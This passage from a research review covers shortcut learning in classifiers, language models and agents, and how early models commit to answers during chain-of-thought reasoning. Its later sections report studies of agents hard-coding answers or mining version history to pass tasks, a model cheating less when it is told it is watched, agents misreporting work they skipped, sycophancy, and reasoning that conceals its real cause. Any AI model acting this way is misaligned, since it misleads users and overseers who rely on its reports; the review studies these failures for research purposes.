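D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on digits whose colour perfectly matched the label in training but was random in the test. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images for cancer detection, with test images from a hospital absent from the labelled training data. On this set, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from another one. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in different visual styles, the single model's accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

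### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis and D-BAT can separate two rules only if the unlabelled data include inputs on which the rules disagree. More photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would not help, because classifying them by bird or by background would produce the same labels.

Even if the unlabelled data include some exceptions, they may provide only a weak incentive to use the intended feature. Suppose that 5% of the unlabelled birds had mismatched backgrounds, as in the Waterbirds training data, with equal numbers of each label. The mutual information between a head that reads the bird and one that reads the background would be 0.71 bits instead of zero. A head could reduce the penalty further by varying its answers on the unlabelled images with something irrelevant, such as brightness. Lee and colleagues used the balanced Waterbirds validation images,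 an unusually favourable case.

D-BAT has a related weakness, which Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn to distinguish the two sets instead of using a new feature. For example, if the unlabelled photographs were all darker, the second model could classify bright photographs by their background and give the opposite answer for dark ones. It would fit the training labels and disagree with the first model without learning anything about birds.

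On images that combine a digit with a photograph, D-BAT's score depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. It scored 73.3% when they contained the same cars and trucks as the test, and 58.0% when they contained other objects, such as frogs and cats. Ordinary training scored 50.0%.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods and found them highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. Each worked best with a different kind of unlabelled data and could do much worse with other kinds. This may be because the two penalties reward different things. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, which conflicts with the training labels when some of those images resemble the training data. DivDis rewards independence, which allows the heads to agree on about half the images when both answers are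 equally common. Benoit and colleagues also found that diversity alone was not enough for a model to work in new settings, and that adding more hypotheses did not solve these problems in practice.

#### Diversity without unlabelled data

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to produce varied models without special assumptions about the task. Yunis trained models in successive rounds on images combining digits and photographs, and pushed later models to learn more than the digit. Using probes, Yunis found much more information about the photographs in the middle layers of models from late rounds than in those from early rounds.

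This technique did not beat an ordinary ensemble in larger image networks. A different penalty, on how similarly two networks represent the relationships between examples, substantially improved results there. Yunis measured the improvement by training a linear classifier on the networks' features and testing it on shifted data. In language modelling, neither this penalty nor several alternatives improved on ordinary ensembles, and there is little evidence yet that the approach helps. The success on small images may therefore depend on how clearly their features separate.

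### Outside information and abstention

After producing a good set of models, researchers still have to choose which one to use. Teney and colleagues stress that the training data cannot determine this choice.

Labelling a few well-chosen examples can show which model to choose. For systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proposes labelling, at each step, the example that would eliminate the most remaining shortcuts. Choosing examples at random wastes labels on cases where all the candidate models agree. If they disagree on 5% of examples, finding one that helps takes about 20 random labels on average.

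Data from several sources can also provide the missing information if the spurious feature's link with the label varies between them, as invariant risk minimisation requires. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures this variation with a quantity γ. When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal the right features. In one setting the paper analyses, the number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number.

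When no such information is available, a system can abstain and pass the case to a person when its models disagree. In Waterbirds, a model that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background would disagree on the 5% of training images where the bird and background don't match. If both models identified their cue perfectly, abstaining on those images would leave only correct answers, but the system would have to abstain on half of the balanced test images. Choosing the model that classifies by the bird would avoid this, so abstention is mainly useful until someone can make that choice.

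Several studies use disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues compared D-BAT with ordinary ensembles by training both on five categories of photographs, then showing them pictures from other categories. The ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident in their answers, while most of D-BAT's confidence scores were below 70%. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on familiar pictures, at 91.2% compared with 92%. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes auditing decision systems partly by how clearly a group of similarly accurate models favours one answer.

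For decisions about people, Marx and colleagues suggest that developers could give the favourable prediction to anyone whose result depends on the choice of model, or deploy no model at all. They prefer to report how much the models disagree and give the people affected a say, rather than prescribe one solution.

Agreement among models is a less reliable signal than disagreement. Teney and colleagues' 32 ordinary networks all relied on the digit, so if the digit pointed to the wrong category, they would usually all give the same wrong answer and the system would not abstain.

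## Shortcuts in large language models and agents, 2022–2026

BERT and the other language models in the early shortcut studies learned each task from its own labelled dataset and picked up that dataset's flaws. Large language models first learn from a wide variety of text and can then attempt a new task from instructions alone, so the habits of one group of crowdworkers should affect them much less. Later models handle sentences like those in HANS far better, but they can still pick up shortcuts in later stages of training and even from the prompt.

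### Cue words in prompts

In-context learning often involves putting a few solved examples of a task in a language model's prompt. The model's parameters do not change, but the examples can contain a spurious feature just as a training set can. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added cue words to the examples so that a given word was paired with one label. When that word appeared in a test input with a different label, models tended to predict the label paired with the word. Larger models could be more affected than smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at learning patterns from a prompt, including unintended ones.

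In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of shortcut, including word overlap. Larger models were again more likely to use shortcuts, with or without solved examples in the prompt. Adding solved examples generally made results worse. Asking models to reason in writing before answering noticeably reduced their use of shortcuts.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. They do show that scale alone did not solve the problem.

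### Medical questions with something changed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that works out the diagnosis should choose this option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, but one that relies on the most familiar pairing of symptoms and answer will probably choose a wrong option.

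On 68 such questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, fell by 8.8 percentage points. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, released a month earlier, fell by 38.2 points, from about 81% to 43%. Part of the drop may occur because the altered questions are harder, since choosing "none of the other answers" requires rejecting every alternative instead of just recognising the right option. As of December 2026, both models are several generations old.

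A simpler test is to remove the evidence. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models medical questions without the images that came with them. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. As with the hypothesis-only tests on SNLI, this does not show that a model ignores the images when it has them.

Changing a single word in the input gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, then changed only the word for the patient's gender. None of the 16 diagnoses depends on gender once the clinical evidence is known, yet the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. Some of these changes may reflect a general sensitivity to small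 edits, which is common in models of this size, rather than a rule about gender.

Written reasoning was a poor remedy here. It corrected 35.7% of the model's errors but spoiled 47.5% of its correct answers. Sakib and colleagues developed an alternative that reads which answer the model favours at successive layers and adjusts its output:

- If the early and late layers agree and the preference grows stronger, it reinforces that preference.
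- If they agree on "yes" but the preference hardly grows, it pushes the other way.
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. Gender should not have affected the hypertension answers, but 53.5% of them changed with it. The method reduced that share to 38.0% without being given gender as the feature to correct.

### Tool calls triggered by a cue

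Many language models now work as agents, which can call tools such as a web search or a program that runs Python code. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. This reward does not depend on which tools the agent used, so an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results, answer correctly and still earn the full reward.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind. For factual questions, the cue was a line resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction on formatting the answer.

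The cue and the subject matter predicted the right tool equally well. An agent could therefore earn the same reward by learning to search when a question asked for a fact or when the cue appeared. Similarly, an agent trained on CoinRun could earn its reward by learning to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level.

To tell the two rules apart, the researchers added the cue to maths problems, where searching doesn't help, and compared the share of problems on which the agent searched with and without the cue. DeepMath supplied the training problems, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems. The last column shows results for agents trained with a penalty for unnecessary tool calls.

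| Cue | Test problems | Searched, cue absent | Searched, cue present | Searched, cue present, after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
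| Format instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by less than two points in agents trained on the same questions without one. Most of the effect therefore came from training.

The web-index line made the agent search on 39.2% more of the GSM8K problems, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the line, so checking the answers alone would not always reveal this change in behavior. The format instruction reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

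#### Why only some cues worked

The opposite shortcut did not form when Yang and colleagues trained agents on maths problems with code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell. On factual questions, the cues raised the agents' rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points, about the same rise as in agents trained without cues.

They noticed that the agents had improved at only one of the two tasks. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. A shortcut might form only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well. But the code-like cues might also have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped them round:

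| | Cue on factual questions, where the agent improved | Cue on maths problems, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cue suggests searching | Up to 39.2 points more searching | Almost no effect on Python calls |
| Cue suggests code | At most 3.5 points more searching | Little or no effect on Python calls |

A strong shortcut formed only when the task was well learned and the cue already suggested the tool. The second condition resembles what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call availability. A model that has read a great deal of text already connects a web index with searching, so it has less to learn in training than if the cue were a line of code.

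The importance of skill is less certain. The two tasks differ in subject and tool as well as in how much the agent improved, and any of these could explain the result. A training run in which the agent did get better at maths would test this more directly. If Yang and colleagues are right, though, developers should expect more shortcuts of this kind as agents become more capable.

#### A penalty for unnecessary calls

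To correct the behaviour, the researchers changed the reward to

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged a tool call necessary if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool. A correct answer reached after two unnecessary searches now received no reward.

The agents almost stopped searching on maths problems. With the cue present, their accuracy on GSM8K was 91.8% to 92.8%, compared with 81.6% to 86.4% for agents trained with the same cues and the original reward.

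The judge supplies information that the original reward lacked, much as group labels do for Group DRO. But its task was easy here because it could treat every web search on a maths problem as unnecessary. Judging would be harder on questions where a search sometimes helps, and a judge's mistakes might train the agent to avoid useful calls.

### Misleading records in an agent's memory

An agent can also pick up a shortcut without further training. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to the current one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied what happens when these records contain a misleading association.

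For example, when an agent in a simulated household is asked to heat something, it retrieves past records that mention a microwave, and the correct action is to go to the microwave. The task determines both which records are retrieved and which action is correct, but the agent may instead choose the action because the word "microwave" appears in its records. This shortcut will fail when a record mentions a microwave but the task does not need one.

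The common cause here, the type of task, is recorded, but in other cases it is not. For instance, a user's unstated preference may affect both what the agent stores and which action is right.

The third source of misleading associations is the choice of what to store. Suppose an agent saves a record only if the task was quick or successful. Every slow task in its memory will then be a success, so slowness will seem to predict success even if the two are unrelated, which statisticians call collider bias.

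The study tested four memory systems with three language models on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Memory improved accuracy on the original tasks but made the agents rely much more on misleading associations when these were present. With Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks, one of the memory systems, AriGraph, raised accuracy from 51.9% to 86.2%. When the common cause behind a misleading association was unrecorded, AriGraph also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 7.3% to 77.4%.

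Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a model without a memory cannot retrieve a misleading record. The benchmark also selects cases where such associations exist, so its figures measure how agents respond to misleading records, not how often real agents encounter them.

*The Trap of Trajectory* argues that retrieving fewer records would not solve the problem, because the same matching process finds both the useful records and the misleading ones. A cue in memory also lasts longer than one in a prompt, which disappears when the task ends. If the agent acts on the cue, the action becomes a new record that seems to support the cue. In the experiments, one misleading retrieval still affected accuracy several steps later, although performance sometimes partly recovered.

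The proposed correction, CAMEL, changes the agent's memory but not the language model. When the agent stores a record, CAMEL removes the part of the record's numerical representation that comes from the shared context, such as the type of task. During a search, it ranks records lower if their apparent relevance depends on that context. CAMEL reduced reliance on all three kinds of misleading association and maintained or improved accuracy on ordinary tasks.

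### Training a model to agree with itself

A more general correction might be consistency training, which trains the model to give similar answers when someone rewords a question or asks it several times. Developers like it because it needs few or no known correct answers to train on. However, it can leave a shortcut in place, because a model that always follows the same cue gives consistent answers whenever the cue is present.

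Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained particular faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the effect of consistency training on them. For one fault, they used restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" tended to go with a score of 3 or 4. They reversed this link in the test.

In five of the methods, the model produces new answers to train on, usually by comparing, checking or revising its own attempts. These methods had no consistent effect on the restaurant shortcut. Reliance on it fell in 50% of 173 runs, and the average change was less than four points for every method.

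The other two methods train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. The method that compares the model's answers reduced the fault by an average of 13.2 points, while the method that compares its internal activations increased it by 9.5. With only 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that consistency training entrenches or removes this shortcut.

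#### Agreeing with the user

Africa and Mani found that consistency training strengthened sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The sycophancy in this experiment also fits the definition of a shortcut, although they treat sycophancy and spurious correlations as separate faults. The models had learned from examples in which a user always proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They could have fitted every example either by checking the arithmetic or by simply agreeing.

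In the test, where the user's answer was wrong, the five methods that generate new training answers reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, so they usually made this shortcut worse. The damage depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions.

It is unclear why agreement grew stronger while the restaurant shortcut did not. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training amplifies stable faults. They compared the answers a small and a large model gave to the same prompts. Sycophantic answers were similar, with the same validation and praise, whereas attempts to game a test differed about ten times as much. Consistency training usually reduced the gaming.

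Selection also seems to matter, since sycophancy did not increase when the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, without scoring or revising it. They prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. But in most of their experiments, the scores were only weakly related to the faults, so this effect can explain only part of the results.

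### Shortcuts and recognised loopholes

The network that sorted stars and moons by location had no information indicating that it was meant to use shape. A modern agent that writes the expected answers directly into a program instead of solving the problem may be able to recognise that the user would object. If it does, it is knowingly using a loophole rather than unknowingly relying on a learned shortcut.

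It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the result alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls hard-coded answers and similar behaviour "cheating", but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. Researchers can learn more by telling the model that the behaviour is forbidden, or that someone is measuring it, and then checking whether the behaviour changes.

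Tests by the security company Endor Labs show why forbidding shortcuts helps only in some cases. Some coding agents had found the answers to programming tasks in a project's version history. Instructions not to look there largely ended the practice in other models, but Claude Fable 5 still produced 38 cases that the company classed as cheating. Of these, 33 came from solutions the model had memorised in training, which an instruction cannot remove.

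Evidence that a model recognises a loophole is stronger when the model behaves differently under observation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes tests by Goodhart Labs, which builds environments containing tempting but illegitimate ways to succeed. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

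If Fable 5.2 had merely misunderstood the task, a remark about benchmarks should have made little difference, though the remark may also have worked as a hint to follow the rules more carefully. The post describes the research as very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment.

Across all of Goodhart Labs' tests, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But in some runs, Fable 5.2 reported using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid a real difference in what the program did. It also exploited weak grading in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice concludes that the large improvement was limited to traps the model could recognise.

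Other agents also give misleading reports, often about unfinished work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent delivered its conclusions without opening every file, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not tell the user that it had skipped some. In the runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

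## When a language model settles on its answer, 2023–2026

A chain of thought can give a false account of how a model reached its answer by leaving out the real cause, much as an agent misreports its work when it skips files without mentioning it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can use written reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. In experiments described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Some models trained to reason at length wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using one.

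A hint might determine a model's answer before the reasoning begins, or it might steer the reasoning itself. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which answer the model is most likely to give at each point in its chain of thought.

### Forced answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a simple way to test when a model settles on its answer, now usually called forced answering. They cut a chain of thought short, made the model answer at once, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full chain. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 chains for each question and cutting every chain after each sentence in turn. The chains averaged only about four sentences.

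The table shows four of the eight sets. The score is roughly the share of forced answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain.

| Questions | Score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
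| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning.

Changing an answer late does not always improve it. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have replaced nearly as many right answers with wrong ones as it corrected.

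Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content. Accuracy did not rise, which suggests the benefit of reasoning came from what the model wrote. On most of the question sets, larger models relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more questions without it.

### Commitment time and lead

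Lanham and colleagues counted how often the forced answer matched the final one. By that measure, a model that prefers an answer by 51% to 49% looks the same as one that is almost certain. Zhang and colleagues instead follow the strength of the preference from token to token, using the log-odds δ of "yes" over "no". As explained earlier, commitment is the first point at which δ favours the eventual answer by a margin of at least 2, with no later reversal. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the visible answer:

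lead = position of the answer − position of commitment

Suppose that a model writes six tokens of reasoning and then "yes" as the seventh.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | answer: "yes" |
| Probability of "yes" | 57% | 38% | 92% | 86% | 93% | 96% | |

The model commits at token 3, and the lead is 7 − 3 = 4 tokens. At token 4, δ falls below the margin, but "yes" is still ahead, so this does not count as a reversal. If δ had been −0.1 at token 4, the model would have committed at token 5 and the lead would have been 2 tokens.

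Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. In the main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line form with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". Two variants changed the wording of the form or of the verdict. In another task, the model had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another pair.

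In the three even-or-odd tasks, the model settled on its answer an average of 17 to 20 tokens before stating it, and the answer appeared after 41 to 54 tokens. In the comparison task, the average lead was 31 tokens out of about 37, so the model typically settled within about the first six tokens. It may have been able to determine which pair was larger directly from the question.

The even-or-odd results are less striking than the averages suggest, because a few long leads raise the averages. The median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, roughly the distance on the form from the total to the verdict. In a typical case, the model may have settled when it finished adding up, as a person would. In a rerun with tightly controlled formatting, the average leads fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for these tasks and to 13.7 for the comparison. Four tokens is about the distance from "even" on the fourth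 line to "yes" on the fifth, and a reader could already work out the answer from the fourth line.

The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the first word of reasoning. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions of four kinds and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Their probe was the difference between two averages:

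w = (average activations before a final "yes") − (average activations before a final "no")

On new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w and used this to predict the model's final answer. The table gives the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also shows what happened when they replaced a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly with dots or with a subtly wrong version. The ranges cover all five models.

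| Question | AUC before reasoning | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
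| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe worked best on tasks where reasoning added little to accuracy, and worst on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues think the models worked out the answer to the deduction problems while writing.

They then tested whether the direction w influenced the answer. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token to push it towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

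The written reasoning often changed to match the new answer. Asked about Lionel Messi, a steered model wrote that he was a basketball player and drew a wrong conclusion from this. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable false premise requires intact reasoning, so steering must have done more than disrupt the model. Their own classification only partly supports this argument. They used another language model to sort the steered chains. In a random sample of 200, it classified 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks more like a model breaking down. It classified only 47 as having false premises and a conclusion that fitted them.

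The pushing also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice between "yes" and "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have changed a decision that the model made before it started writing.

None of the five models had special training in long reasoning. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, which did have this training, the probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did.

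### Easy recall and hard science

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain of thought:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

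The questions came from two multiple-choice sets with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, but the monitor became as accurate only later. On the science questions, no method predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer well at first, and all three improved together. The table shows the difference between the rate at which the monitor's accuracy rose during the chain and the rate for each of the other methods. A value near zero means that the answer became predictable from the activations or forced answers about as fast as it appeared in the text.

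| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the difference almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but fell by only about half for GPT-OSS, so the contrast between easy and hard questions depends partly on the model.

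Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the probe can already read with confidence. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on recall questions (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident at every step. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

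The word "performative" may overstate the finding. The monitor was instructed not to name an answer until the text supported one, so its delay shows only that the model had not yet written its answer down. A person who recognises the right option at once and then checks the others would produce the same pattern.

Some of the checking reflected real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about twice as often in the other chains as in the 215 confident ones. On one question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 reached 90%. At step 38, the model brought up the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

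The same team tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the recall questions, the probe could generally read the answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models, though its results were similar for three of the middle-sized ones. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

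### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked whether models settle gradually or all at once. Their method uses forced answering after every sentence:

1. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
2. End the reasoning after each sentence in turn and make the model answer.
3. Record each answer and the model's confidence, pᵢ.
4. Find the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

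They call that sentence the commitment boundary. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.10 before it starts reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after five successive sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.70, compared with at most 0.03 at any other sentence.

In GPT-OSS 20B's chains on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence that models settle suddenly. Defining the moment of settling as the largest rise does not show this by itself, because every chain has a largest rise, even one in which confidence grows almost evenly.

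Models reached the boundary at very different points. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

Models often did change their answers in the reasoning before the boundary. On the mathematics problems, some GPT-OSS 20B chains reached a confident answer that the model later abandoned. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer.

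#### Text after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they raised or lowered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems by up to 5.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
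| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary clearly did more damage, but the design of the comparison made this result more likely. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text, whereas when they altered the later text, the model still had the correct working before it. Even so, the heavier changes to the later text altered 28% of the answers. The later text can therefore affect the answer when it contains errors, although it may add nothing when it is correct.

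Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later text may still be useful. It might make the model's confidence more accurate or help it answer follow-up questions, but their test does not measure either effect.

#### Which chains the study left out

The results cover only selected chains. Scalena and colleagues excluded chains for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and required the full reasoning to raise confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also dropped chains where two different answers began with the same token, because their measure could confuse the two answers. This overlap affected about 9% of chains on average, but 57% of Gemma 4's chains on one of the mathematics sets.

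Leaving out questions that need no reasoning probably makes commitment look later than it usually is, because the model may have an answer to those questions before the chain of thought begins, as Boppana and colleagues often found for recall. Gemma 4's early boundary therefore does not come from including easy questions.

The study includes only chains in which confidence in the right answer rises by at least 0.5. This makes a sharp boundary easier to find, because every chain contains a large rise and those in which the model stayed uncertain are excluded. The rule also excludes most chains that end in a wrong answer, since reasoning towards a wrong answer rarely raises confidence in the right one. The study therefore supports a narrower claim, that when reasoning is needed and succeeds, one sentence usually accounts for most of the gain in confidence. It provides little evidence about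 how models settle on wrong answers, which is when early commitment does the most harm.

### Difficulty and model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that early commitment depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies covered different ranges of difficulty. Boppana and colleagues compared recall questions with multi-step science questions, which differ widely in difficulty. Scalena and colleagues used only demanding problems and then removed the questions that each model could already answer, so the remaining questions varied less in difficulty.

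The percentages in the boundary study also depend on how much a model writes after it settles on an answer. Suppose two models both settle after 500 tokens, then one writes another 300 tokens of checking and the other writes another 2,500. Their boundaries fall at 63% and 17% of the chain, so the second model appears to settle much earlier even though both needed the same amount of reasoning. Differences in the amount of checking could therefore explain much of the gap between GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4.

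A problem's difficulty probably has more influence on how much reasoning a model needs before it settles on an answer, while the model's training probably has more influence on how long it continues afterwards. Reporting the number of tokens before the model settles, as well as the percentage, would help test this. Difficulty also has to be judged relative to the model, because a problem that takes a small model several steps may be simple recall for a large one.

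### Whether a readable answer is a decided one

Several of these results show that a probe can read an answer the model may still change. The probe predicted the wrong answer to the Python question with 90% confidence before the model changed course. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, a probe could read the answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly in advance, but subtly wrong reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. The researchers describe such answers as formed early but still open to revision.

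Zhang and colleagues also found that a readable preference can be hard to control. When they pushed activations in the direction associated with "yes" or "no", δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6. No final answers changed in a small follow-up test. The preference may still affect the answer, since the push may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

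In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a case where a model's answer could be read from its activations only at the end of its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict this decision from activations at different points in the reasoning. Because a probe might only be picking up clues in the conversation, they also trained a simple classifier on the conversation's words alone, which had an AUC of 0.63.

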